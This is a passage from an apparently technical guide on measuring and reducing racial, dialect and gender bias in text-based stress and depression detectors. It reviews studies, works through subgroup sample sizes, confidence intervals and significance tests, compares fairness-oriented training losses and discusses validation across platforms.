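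The odd result could be chance. Even if the true correlations were equal, samples of 434 people per group would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 0.204 and 0.126 about a quarter of the time. The BERT models show the same pattern, but their results come from the same people, so they add little evidence. The result could also be real. If signs that are strong in White users' posts are fainter in Black users' posts, a model could learn roughly the right weights from Black users' posts and then do better on White users' posts because the signs there are stronger.

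Wang also objects that the researchers used BERT badly, taking its output as fixed numbers instead of fine-tuning it. The table supports this, because the BERT models did worse than the word-and-topic models in all four comparisons. But the same method reached 0.347 for White users, so its weakness alone can't explain the racial gap. A better model would have to find signs in Black users' posts that depend on context and that word counts would miss. De Freitas expects newer language models to be better at this, partly because they were trained on more text by Black writers. Fine-tuning one on the same posts would test this, but Rai and colleagues published average language scores, not the posts, so outsiders can't easily do it.

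The questionnaire is another possible cause. The correlations would fall if some Black participants understated their symptoms and others didn't, but not if all of them understated their symptoms by the same amount. Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the PHQ-9 worked similarly across racial groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

### A sign that a stress detector may rely on

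Stress detectors may use some of the same signs. Turcan and McKeown found more first-person words in Dreaddit's stressed passages than in the others (9.81% versus 6.53%). A detector trained on those passages could learn to treat "I" as a sign of stress. If using "I" isn't associated with stress in Black writers either, that part of the score would be useless for them.

The resulting errors might be false alarms instead of misses. Suppose "I" words make up 9% of Black writers' text whether or not the writers are stressed. A crude detector that flagged any text above 8% would flag nearly all of these writers, giving it high sensitivity for Black writers but almost no specificity.

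This is an inference from two different kinds of evidence. Rai and colleagues studied depression and compared people over thousands of words, while Dreaddit's figures compare short passages labelled for stress. A fine-tuned model also uses much more than pronouns. A developer can test how much "I" affects the scores by removing it from messages that keep their meaning without it, so that "I can't sleep" becomes "can't sleep". If the scores change a lot, the next step is to check whether "I" use is associated with stress within each racial group.

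### Twitter data with equal numbers

Aguirre and colleagues had already found a similar problem on Twitter. They trained logistic regression models on word frequencies, topics and LIWC categories to tell depressed users from controls, then balanced the larger of their two datasets, Multitask, in different ways. These are the F1 scores:

| Group | All the data | Balanced to match a national survey | Equal numbers |
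|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Balancing the data to include equal numbers from each group shrank the gap between White men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20, mostly because the score for White men fell by 0.15. The score for men of colour rose by only 0.03. The model probably got worse for White men because balancing the data meant discarding many of them. Matching the data to the survey helped men of colour more, but their score was still much lower than any other group's.

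The results for women of colour are a reason for caution. F1 was highest for them in Multitask, but in the smaller CLPsych dataset it was 0.41 for them and 0.76 for men of colour. A real difference in how people express depression probably wouldn't reverse between two Twitter datasets that share some users. The groups were small, and the researchers guessed everyone's race from their tweets, so a few unusual or mislabelled people could have changed the scores a lot.

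When the researchers added users to CLPsych in stages, the models kept improving for people of colour even after the training data included every available person of colour. White users' tweets must therefore have contained some signs of depression that carry over to other groups. More data of any kind may help, although it may not close the gap.

The pronoun results agree fairly well with those from Facebook. In CLPsych, depressed people of colour used first-person pronouns no more than controls did. In Multitask, this was true only of men of colour, the group for whom the classifier did worst. The comparison is imperfect because Aguirre and colleagues counted "I" and "we" together. On Facebook, people who were more depressed used "I" more and "we" less, so a combined count could hide a difference.

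Another possible remedy is to add each user's race and gender as inputs, which could let the model weight the same word differently across groups. Aguirre and colleagues tried adding these labels and saw no significant change in performance. But a logistic regression with race as one more input can only raise or lower everyone's score in a group. To learn that "I" matters for one group and not another, it needs a term for that combination, like *d* in the equation above.

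### Written answers about stress

People in different groups may also have different sources of stress. In *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*, Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik (2022) analysed the written answers about stress from the University of Maryland project described earlier. The survey also asked how people had dealt with the stress, and a separate questionnaire measured their depressive symptoms.

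Money worries came up in every racial group, but other subjects varied. Black respondents were more likely than others to mention their community and religion. Asian American respondents wrote more about scheduling and balancing their time, and Latino respondents about government, bereavement and basic needs. White respondents wrote more about family and about ways of coping, such as therapy and yoga. Training a stress detector mostly on one group's answers would give it few examples of some of these subjects.

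The researchers then trained models to predict from an answer whether its writer had depressive symptoms. The models did best for Latino respondents and worst for Asian American respondents, so this gap was between two minorities. This may be because some sources of stress are more closely tied to depression than others. Someone with too many deadlines may be very stressed without being depressed. If so, a stress detector might do well on the same Asian American answers, even though the depression models did poorly.

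The ranking is unreliable in any case. The researchers set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which would include only about 25 answers from Asian Americans. They measured fairness with ε, where the chance of a given prediction among people with the same true label can differ between two groups by a factor of up to e^ε. For logistic regression, ε was 0.20 on the tuning data and 1.61 on the test data, so the largest factor rose from 1.2 to 5.0. This jump suggests that a handful of people determined the results for some groups.

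The choice of language model made little difference. MentalBERT did about as well as plain BERT, so its extra training on Reddit's mental health forums apparently didn't help much with survey answers.

### Dialect

A detector can also misread the form of a message. AAVE has its own grammar, which includes "be" for habitual actions and sentences that leave out "is", as in "She a nurse". Dorn and colleagues, whose annotators and emotion models disagreed about the anger in tweets, measured the density of such features in each tweet. They used software to score each feature from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores.

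They found that some of the disagreement had to do with swear words. In AAVE, a word that outsiders consider rude may only add emphasis, as in "some random-ass bar". Such words influenced the models and the outside annotators significantly more than they did the annotators who spoke AAVE.

Dorn and colleagues also ran the models on all 2.7 million tweets in their collection. SpanEmo, the popular model with many false alarms for anger, tended to detect more anger in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (correlation 0.27). Most of those tweets had no human labels, so the correlation could reflect model bias, real anger, or both. The false alarms on the labelled tweets suggest that bias explains at least part of it.

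These errors could carry over into a stress detector. In Ivey and Gauch's best design, the detector is trained on an emotion model's labels, so if that model mislabels harmless AAVE as angry, some of the training labels will be false. A developer who uses this design should first have AAVE speakers check a sample of the emotion labels.

The problem extends to speech. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) used YouTube and Twitter data and two sets of interviews to compare tools that rate how toxic or negative a text is. Most tools were biased against African American English in most settings. A detector that uses transcripts may also make errors because speech recognition got the words wrong. Dorn and colleagues cite evidence that Zoom's automatic captions are significantly less accurate for AAVE.

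Dialect and race need separate tests. Many Black Americans don't write in AAVE, and some people who aren't Black use features of it. The detector's average performance across all Black patients could hide a serious problem for those who write in AAVE, and a test of only AAVE messages could make the detector look worse for Black patients than it is.

### Screening by large language models

A large language model needs no labelled examples of stress, so it may depend less on who wrote a particular dataset. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on interviews with 555 US adults, about 78% of them White. The interviewers asked about stressful experiences, emotions, coping and support, but not directly about psychiatric symptoms. Trained clinicians separately diagnosed the participants using a structured interview, and the researchers used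 these diagnoses as the reference standard. The table gives the percentage of people each model classified correctly.

| Model | Depression, White | Depression, non-White | Anxiety, White | Anxiety, non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 81 | 74 | 65 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 78 | 73 | 63 | 48 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 68 | 50 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86 | 82 | 71 | 71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84 | 81 | 69 | 56 |

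All five models were less accurate on depression for non-White participants, by 3 to 8 percentage points. With only about 120 non-White participants, any one of these differences could be due to chance, and the five aren't independent because they come from the same interviews. DeepSeek and GPT-5 Mini had larger gaps on anxiety, 15 and 13 points, which are harder to attribute to chance, but GPT-4.1 Mini had none. For PTSD the gaps were 4 points or less, and three of the five models did slightly better for non-White participants at detecting whether someone had any current disorder. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the racial variation as modest and dependent on the model.

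Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Only 81 of the 555 participants had depression, so a model that never flagged anyone would be right 85% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4.1 Mini. If depression was more common among the non-White participants, a model that rarely flags people would be less accurate for them even if it detected depression equally well in both groups. Grouping all non-White participants together could also hide differences among them. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) found that a language model did best on African American participants in another set of interviews.

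Zhu and colleagues counted certain phrases in the explanations GPT-4.1 Mini wrote for its answers and found a kind of mistake that seems especially relevant to stress. When the model missed people with anxiety or PTSD, its explanations mentioned more symptoms than when it correctly flagged them. It was more likely to answer "no" when its explanations mentioned coping, support from others or being able to function. The researchers caution that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

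A stress detector with this tendency would miss people who are under great strain but still going to work and seeing friends. The tendency could affect some racial groups more than others, but it isn't obvious which. In the Maryland survey, White respondents wrote more about coping, while Black respondents wrote more about religion, which can also be a source of support. To find out which groups are affected more, a developer could add the same sentence about coping to messages from each group and compare how much the scores fall.

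### When a stated identity changes the answer

Some errors come from how people write, but a large language model might also change its answer just because a message mentions the writer's race. To test for this, a developer can add a phrase such as "as a Black woman" or "as a White woman" to real messages and leave everything else the same. The scores should normally not change unless race is relevant to the stress the message describes.

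Suppose a developer runs 500 messages in both versions, and the model flags only the White version of 30 messages and only the Black version of 12. If race had no effect, these 42 differences should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The model flags 3.6 percentage points fewer messages when the writer is Black. Language models can also give different answers to identical text, so the developer should run each version more than once to see how many changes are random.

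Experiments on stated or perceived identity have had mixed results. *Can AI Relate* (2024) examined GPT-4's replies to people seeking mental health support on social media. The replies were 2% to 15% less empathetic to Black posters, and 5% to 17% less empathetic to Asian posters, than to White posters or those whose race was unknown. GPT-4 is now an old model. The audit also measured the tone of its replies, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4 would miss distress in these groups.

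In medicine more broadly, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviewed 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups. Another found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy, and a third found none in how positive or subjective GPT's health-related writing was.

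Newer models may do better, at least in radiology. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared three models' diagnostic accuracy by patients' race, using text alone. GPT-5's accuracy did not differ significantly by race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few significant differences, all among men and each with only one of three prompt styles. In one case, Claude was less accurate for Hispanic men than for White men, with an odds ratio of 0.91. If accuracy for White men were 70%, that would mean 68% for Hispanic men. The study made 108 such comparisons, so about five would look significant by chance even if race had no effect. It found roughly that many, so these results are weak evidence of bias.

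A model can pass this kind of test and still react to identity when a message only hints at it. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* notes that developers train current models to avoid overt stereotypes. According to *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026), this training often targets identities stated in the prompt, so a test may give different results depending on whether it states an identity, implies it or leaves it out. Patients rarely state their race when they write to a clinic, but they may mention a church, a neighbourhood or a relative's name. A developer should therefore test both explicit labels and hints like these.

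Swapping identities also can't show whether signs of distress carry over between racial groups. A model that ignored race would pass every swap, but it could still miss distress in Black patients if it had learned only how White people describe theirs. Rewriting White patients' messages in AAVE wouldn't fix this, because it would only test the developer's idea of how Black patients write. The developer needs messages that Black patients wrote themselves and a separate measure of how stressed they were.

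## Measure performance in each subgroup with enough patients

A test that includes hundreds of people can still give a very unreliable estimate of a detector's sensitivity in a minority group, because only the group's stressed members count towards that estimate. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, by Junias, Kini and Chaspari, is an example from depression research. They fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa on transcripts from a set of 189 interviews, using an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 as the reference standard. The model detected 71% of depressed White participants, 46% of depressed African American participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants.

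But there were only three depressed Hispanic participants. (The paper's counts by race don't add up to its total, but this figure appears twice.) If the model's true sensitivity for Hispanic people were 71%, it would still miss all three about 2.5% of the time, since 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 = 0.024. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, therefore runs from 0 to about 71%. So the model might be useless for Hispanic people or as good for them as it was for White people.

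### Choose the subgroups before seeing any results

Before running the detector, the developer should write down which subgroups to compare and on which measures. Otherwise it's easy to mistake a chance difference for bias. If a detector works equally well for everyone and a tester runs ten independent subgroup checks at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one subgroup will appear to differ. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a set of software tools for this kind of testing, warn against choosing which differences to test after looking at the results.

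Searching for subgroups where a detector performs unexpectedly poorly is still worthwhile, as long as the tester treats the findings as tentative. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes a method that splits patients into subgroups for which a risk model's accuracy differs. It cautions that results for very small subgroups may not recur and suggests checking them in independent data.

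Patients should state their own race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and first language, because guesses from names or writing style are too often wrong for small groups. Some patients will decline. *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (Shelke, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 27.5% of participants withholding demographic information because of privacy concerns and past discrimination. The tester should report results for these patients as a separate group instead of dropping them. In the suicide study by Coley and colleagues, the models did much worse for patients with no recorded race than for White patients.

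### What to report for each subgroup

The most useful results to publish are the numbers of people who were stressed and flagged, stressed and missed, unstressed and flagged, and unstressed and unflagged. Anyone can then calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, and see how many people each figure is based on.

Sensitivity and specificity are fairer for comparing groups than F1 and positive predictive value, which also depend on how common stress is in each group. For this reason, Sutariya and Petersen advise against comparing groups on F1. In one of their tests, on images of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because cancer was more common in some, but AUC didn't differ significantly. Positive predictive value still belongs in the report, because it determines how many patients in each group get an unnecessary phone call.

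Each figure needs a confidence interval, and the simplest textbook formula fails in small groups. If a detector finds none of three cases, that formula gives an interval from 0 to 0%, as if the result were certain. The Wilson method, which Sutariya and Petersen use, gives 0 to 56%. The stricter "exact" method gives the upper limit of 71% mentioned above. Either method is acceptable if the tester chooses it beforehand.

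The intervals should also be based on people, not messages. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) estimated anxiety from the sound of speakers' voices, using 229 recordings from 30 people. The 11 recordings of Hispanic women came from two women. A detector that misreads one of a woman's recordings will probably misread most of her others. A standard correction divides the number of recordings by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are. If ρ is 0.5, 246 messages from 50 stressed patients carry about as much information as one message each from 83 patients.

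### How many patients it takes

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use this formula for the number of people a test needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / (*L*² × *P*)

*S* is the expected sensitivity, *L* is the margin of error on either side, and *P* is the share of the group that is stressed. The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. To measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 5 points, an evaluation needs 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 246 stressed people. If 10% of the subgroup is stressed, it must include 2,460 members of the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 5% of a clinic's patients, a random sample would need 49,200 patients.

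| Margin of error | Stressed people needed | Members of the subgroup | Patients in a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 620 | 12,400 |
| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 49,200 |
| 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 136,600 |

Stricter methods require slightly more cases. For the same sensitivity and margin, *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating a blood test, lists 264 instead of 246. Specificity can be measured in a much smaller subgroup because most people aren't stressed. Estimating a specificity of 80% to the same 5-point margin takes only 274 members.

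The numbers in the last column are so large because a random sample consists mostly of people from other groups. Oversampling the subgroup avoids this. The clinic first asks patients which group they belong to, then invites every member of the subgroup and a similar number of other patients to take part. It then needs 2,460 completed stress questionnaires from the subgroup instead of 49,200 from everyone. If 27.5% of the subgroup's members don't state their group, the clinic would have to start with about 3,400 members.

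For a test on chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen also oversampled people with the conditions they were studying, aiming for 35 positive images for each label in each of five racial groups. Even with 35 cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Oversampling stressed patients is also riskier than oversampling patients with a visible lung disease. Stressed people are easiest to find at a counselling service, but their stress has already been recognised in ordinary care, and they may write more openly than patients whose stress was missed. If they do, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

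Oversampling stressed people also inflates positive predictive value, so the tester must recalculate it for the real population:

PPV = *S* × *P* / (*S* × *P* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *P*))

A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are stressed) of 89% in a test where half the people are stressed, but 47% in a clinic where 10% are.

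A developer can recruit patients in stages. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) advises against very large studies unless earlier evidence suggests that the test is accurate. About 60 stressed members of a subgroup are enough to identify a very poor detector. If it detects stress in 30 of the 60, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 37% to 63%, and the developer can fix the detector before recruiting more people.

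### Testing whether a gap is real

The smaller the gap in sensitivity between groups, the more stressed patients the test must include to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 in each group. A drop to 60%, as in the invented clinic, takes only about 80 per group, but a drop to 75% takes about 1,090. Including more majority patients can reduce the number needed from the minority. With 1,000 stressed majority patients, about 190 stressed minority patients are enough to detect the 10-point drop. Adding majority patients beyond 1,000 makes little difference.

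A permutation test, which Sutariya and Petersen recommend, works for any measure. For sensitivity, the tester does the following:

1. Take only the stressed patients, and calculate the gap in sensitivity between the two groups, divided by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random among these patients and calculate the same quantity again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

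When there are several subgroups, the Holm–Bonferroni method limits false findings. Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. The tester compares the smallest with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and the third with 0.05/3 = 0.017, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The first two gaps count as significant, compared with four without the correction.

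Checking whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap can miss real differences, so it is a poor substitute for testing the difference directly. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) treated a gap as substantial only if the intervals didn't overlap. Suppose a detector has sensitivities of 80% and 70% in two groups, each with 200 stressed people. The intervals overlap, running from 74% to 86% and from 64% to 76%, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.02.

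The more common mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". With 30 stressed minority patients and 290 from the majority, a test has only about a 21% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran audits on synthetic patient data with known gaps. How often a gap reached significance correlated more strongly with its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect (0.78) than with its size alone (0.56). They point out that an audit may find no gap just because the subgroup was too small. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Enock (2026) recommends reporting statistical power along with the results. The plainest way to do this is to state the smallest gap that the test would probably have found, which is about 26 points with those 30 patients.

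### Combinations such as Hispanic women

A detector can look fair by gender and by ethnicity but fail people at a particular combination of the two. Here are some invented sensitivities, with the same number of stressed people in each cell:

| | Hispanic | Not Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 90% |
| Men | 90% | 60% |

Sensitivity is 75% for women, men, Hispanic people and non-Hispanic people, so checking gender and ethnicity separately would reveal no problem. Real patterns are unlikely to be this neat, but a milder version could easily go unnoticed.

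The best evidence on such a combination in stress detection comes from *Biased Bots* (Timmons, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The model in that study predicted stress from smartphone and wearable sensor data, apparently not text, so it isn't a stress detector in the sense used here. For 24 hours, 212 young adults answered hourly surveys about how stressed they felt, and their answers were the reference standard. Performance ranged from poor to good across gender and ethnic or racial groups. It was worse for women than for men, and the model overestimated how often Hispanic women were stressed.

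In the interviews, by contrast, the model missed depressed Hispanic participants. The two studies used different data and predicted different things, so their results don't conflict, but a developer can't assume that bias against a group always leads to missed cases. The overestimates may mean that the model misread Hispanic women's data, or that some of the women reported less stress than they felt.

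Few other results are available for comparison. Shelke and colleagues write that researchers have largely neglected gender fairness in stress detection, compared with depression and anxiety. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress studies in students, finds that many of the studies rely on the same few datasets and calls for more diverse samples and better reporting of who took part.

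Subgroups shrink quickly when they are defined by several characteristics at once. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. It had 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, gender and age group, eight had fewer than ten patients.

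Sutariya and Petersen compare each combination of traits with people who differ on every trait in it, so Hispanic women would be compared with non-Hispanic men. This keeps the number of tests down, but a gap could come from gender, ethnicity or both. To find out whether Hispanic women face an additional problem, a developer needs to measure sensitivity in all four groups formed by gender and ethnicity. Suppose sensitivity is 80% for non-Hispanic men, 76% for non-Hispanic women and 74% for Hispanic men. If the two disadvantages add up, it should be about 70% for Hispanic women. If it is 55%, they face an additional problem, and collecting more writing from women in general or from Hispanic people in general may not fix it. Detecting such an extra gap takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a gap of the same size between two groups.

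### When there are too few patients

Most clinics can't reach these numbers alone. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, a subgroup that makes up 5% has 500 members. If 10% of them are stressed, a sensitivity of 80% measured on those 50 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Five such clinics together would have 250 stressed patients in the subgroup, but they would have to use the same stress questionnaire and the same questions about identity. They would also have to report results for each clinic as well as combined results, because "Hispanic" might mean mostly Mexican American patients in one clinic and Puerto Rican patients in another, and a combined figure could hide a difference between them.

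Partial pooling is a statistical way to get more from small groups. It moves each subgroup's result towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is smaller:

estimate = overall + *w* × (subgroup result − overall), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the uncertainty in the subgroup's result, and τ² is how much true sensitivity varies between subgroups. Suppose overall sensitivity is 78%, subgroups typically vary by about 8 points, and the detector finds 6 of 12 stressed patients in one subgroup. The raw result is 50%, but *w* is 0.31, so the estimate is 69%. If the detector had found 60 of 120, *w* would be 0.82 and the estimate would be 55%.

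Herlihy and colleagues use a more elaborate version, a regression that also uses data from related groups. To estimate performance for Hispanic women over 80, it uses results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. On the diabetes data, both versions gave much more accurate estimates than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression also made the confidence intervals up to 20% narrower while keeping them reliable.

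But narrowing an interval by 20% has the same effect as adding only about 56% more patients, so six people become the equivalent of about nine. Partial pooling also moves a small group's result towards the average, so if a detector fails that group, the failure looks milder. A developer should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimate. Even after pooling, Herlihy and colleagues found the intervals for missed cases so wide that they declined to conclude that performance was equal.

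If a group is still too small, the developer should say that the detector hasn't been adequately tested for that group and state how many patients it was tested on. "We tested this detector on four stressed Native American patients, and can't estimate its sensitivity for this group" is more useful than a percentage or a result for a category called "other". Clinicians would then know not to assume that an unflagged patient from that group isn't stressed.

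### Training a detector to be fair

If the test finds a real gap, the developer can collect more data, add training on emotion, change the threshold or change the training objective. Junias and colleagues tried two ways of changing the objective for MentalRoBERTa.

Worst-group loss replaces the average error that ordinary training reduces with the error, or loss, of whichever group is doing worst:

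L = max over groups (L_g)

If the losses are 0.45 for White participants, 0.60 for African American participants and 0.90 for Hispanic participants, training focuses only on reducing the loss for Hispanic participants. Once that loss falls below 0.60, training switches to African American participants. Even a very small group gets this focus if its loss is the highest, but the method does nothing about harm to groups with lower losses until one of them has the highest loss.

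Their second method, the fairness-regularised loss, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest gap between groups:

L = L_base + λ × max |L_i − L_j|

Training can reduce a gap by making predictions worse for the best-off group. Suppose λ is 0.4 and that group supplies a quarter of the examples. Raising its loss by 0.10 adds 0.025 to the base loss but cuts the penalty by 0.04. The total loss falls by 0.015, though the predictions haven't improved for anyone.

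These are the results, as percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so we can calculate specificity from the published figures.

| Training | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | White | 71 | 80 | 55 | 75 |
| Ordinary | African American | 46 | 96 | 71 | 71 |
| Ordinary | Hispanic | 0 | 100 | none flagged | 50 |
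| Worst-group | White | 63 | 67 | 65 | 65 |
| Worst-group | African American | 74 | 71 | 55 | 72 |
| Worst-group | Hispanic | 88 | 69 | 24 | 78 |
| Regularised | White | 98 | 16 | 49 | 57 |
| Regularised | African American | 98 | 15 | 38 | 57 |
| Regularised | Hispanic | 100 | 16 | 12 | 58 |

The regularised loss did better on the paper's fairness score, raising it for Hispanic and White participants from 0.29 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But the model achieved this by flagging almost everyone, including about 84% of the people without depression. Only 12% of the Hispanic participants it flagged were depressed, barely above the rate among all Hispanic participants. The model may have flagged so many people partly because the researchers chose the value of λ that gave the smallest gap in sensitivity, and a model that flags everyone has no gap.

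The score is called "equalized odds", but it is only 1 minus the gap in sensitivity. The usual definition, which Shelke and colleagues use, also requires equal false alarm rates. In another of Junias's tests, GPT-4o-mini was given the interviews, three worked examples and an instruction to treat people equally. Sensitivity was 76% for both men and women, so the fairness score was a perfect 1.00, even though specificity was about 62% for men and 78% for women. The model wrongly flagged about 38% of the men who weren't depressed and 22% of the women who weren't.

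The regularised model would have met even the full definition, since it raised false alarms at nearly the same rate in every group. Because a model can perform equally badly for everyone, a fairness score is only useful alongside each group's sensitivity and specificity.

The worst-group model is more promising. It detected many more of the depressed African American and Hispanic participants, though sensitivity for White participants fell by 8 points and specificity fell in all three groups. Junias and colleagues prefer it because it better balances accuracy and fairness. But the 88% sensitivity for Hispanic participants is an average over repeated runs on the same three depressed people, so it can't establish that the method would work for other depressed Hispanic patients.

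The paper's significance tests have the same weakness, because they compare runs instead of people. With worst-group loss, sensitivity was 82% for women and 73% for men, and the reported p-value was below 0.001. Each run used 19 depressed women and 19 depressed men. For groups of that size, a gap of 8 or 9 points has a p-value of about 0.5. More runs would make the reported p-value smaller without adding anyone to the study.

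The language model mentioned earlier that did best on African American participants was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. With one worked example and no instructions about fairness, its balanced accuracy was 84% for African American participants, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for White participants. Telling it to treat everyone equally barely changed these figures. The ranking is uncertain because only nine of the African American participants were depressed.

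### Retesting after a repair

After repairing a detector, the developer should repeat the whole subgroup test on people whose data were not used to train it or choose the repair. The developer should also test the old and new versions on the same people, which doesn't seem to have happened in Junias's study. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the White participants were depressed in the test of the ordinary model, but nearly half were in the tests of the repaired models. Some of the change in positive predictive value may therefore come from the difference in participants rather than from the repairs.

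Testing both versions on the same people also makes improvements easier to detect. Suppose 100 stressed Hispanic patients take part. Both versions detect stress in 55 of them, the new version alone detects it in another 20, and the old version alone detects it in another 5, so sensitivity rises from 60% to 75%. As in the test with swapped identities, only the 25 patients on whom the versions disagree count. If the repair had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

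Before the retest, the developer should decide how much the detector's performance may fall in any group in exchange for the improvement. A limit on the loss of specificity in each group would have ruled out the regularised model. The limits should also cover groups that weren't part of the original problem, since a change meant to help Hispanic patients could harm Black or older patients.

Results can also vary between training runs. Roy and colleagues tried two repairs 48 times each on their synthetic data. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates every time, but recalibrating the scores for each group narrowed it only 19 of the 48 times. A developer who tried recalibration once and got a good result by chance would be misled. It is better to repeat the repair several times and report the worst result as well as the average.

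A bias correction that works in one patient population may fail in another. ICREA's *Beyond stereotypes* reports that several corrections reduced bias in predicting depression, but none worked perfectly in every population studied. Lab Manager reports similarly that MIT researchers could retrain medical imaging models to be fairer, but the improvement was greatest for the types of patients in the training data. According to Tech Explorist, the study suggests that hospitals test such models on their own patients before using them widely. A clinic that buys a stress detector corrected for bias should do the same, whatever the developer's subgroup results.

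## Validate the detector in the setting where it will be used and set its threshold

Even a test with enough people in every subgroup only measures how a detector performs on text like that in the test. Developers usually test on held-out posts, which they set aside from the same collection as the training data. These posts come from the same forums and have the same kind of labels, so any quirk the model picked up in training will also help it in the test. External validation avoids this by testing the finished model on people, places or platforms that were not used to build it, which for a clinic means its own patients' messages.

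### What a held-out test can hide

*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites work by Harrigian and colleagues, who found that models trained on mental health forums often rely on words like "depressed" and "anxious". These words are common there, but a patient who writes to a clinic about a letter from her landlord may use none of them. Few researchers have tested whether models trained on social media also work on clinical interviews.

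*All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech datasets, points out that researchers have paid little attention to the effects of recording conditions and interviewers. If one interviewer saw most of the depressed patients, a model could learn to recognise that interviewer's habits. A held-out test can also be too easy if the same person's messages appear in both the training and test data, so developers should split the data by person.

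### An audit across platforms

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, measured how far models' scores can fall on text from sources other than the one they were trained on. They trained four language models to classify text as normal, depression, anxiety or stress, using 35,556 posts from a public collection on the dataset-sharing website Kaggle. They then tested the models on held-out Kaggle posts, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets.

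| Test data | AUC, average of all classes | AUC, stress | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (held out) | 0.983–0.987 | 0.966–0.972 | 0.056–0.060 |
| Reddit | 0.637–0.703 | 0.616–0.756 | 0.196–0.229 |
| Twitter | 0.596–0.611 | 0.522–0.542 | 0.499–0.542 |

The model with the highest Reddit scores had those comments in its earlier training data. On Twitter, the models recognised stress barely better than guessing. They classified 41% to 47% of tweets correctly, while labelling every tweet normal would have been correct for 44%.

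Calibration error here is the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and the share that are right. A gap of about 50 points on Twitter means the models typically gave their answers a probability of 95% or more, though over half were wrong.

Pall and Yadav tried two repairs, using a tenth of each new test set (625 Reddit comments and 286 tweets). The first was temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class model, a raw score of 4 becomes a probability of 98%, but dividing it by 8 first gives 62%. Temperature scaling cut the average calibration error by 88%, from 0.364 to 0.044. It changed AUC by less than 0.01 on average, because it makes a model less certain without helping it distinguish people who are stressed from those who aren't. The second repair was to train the models further on the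 same examples, which raised mean AUC by 0.216. That result comes from a single training run per model.

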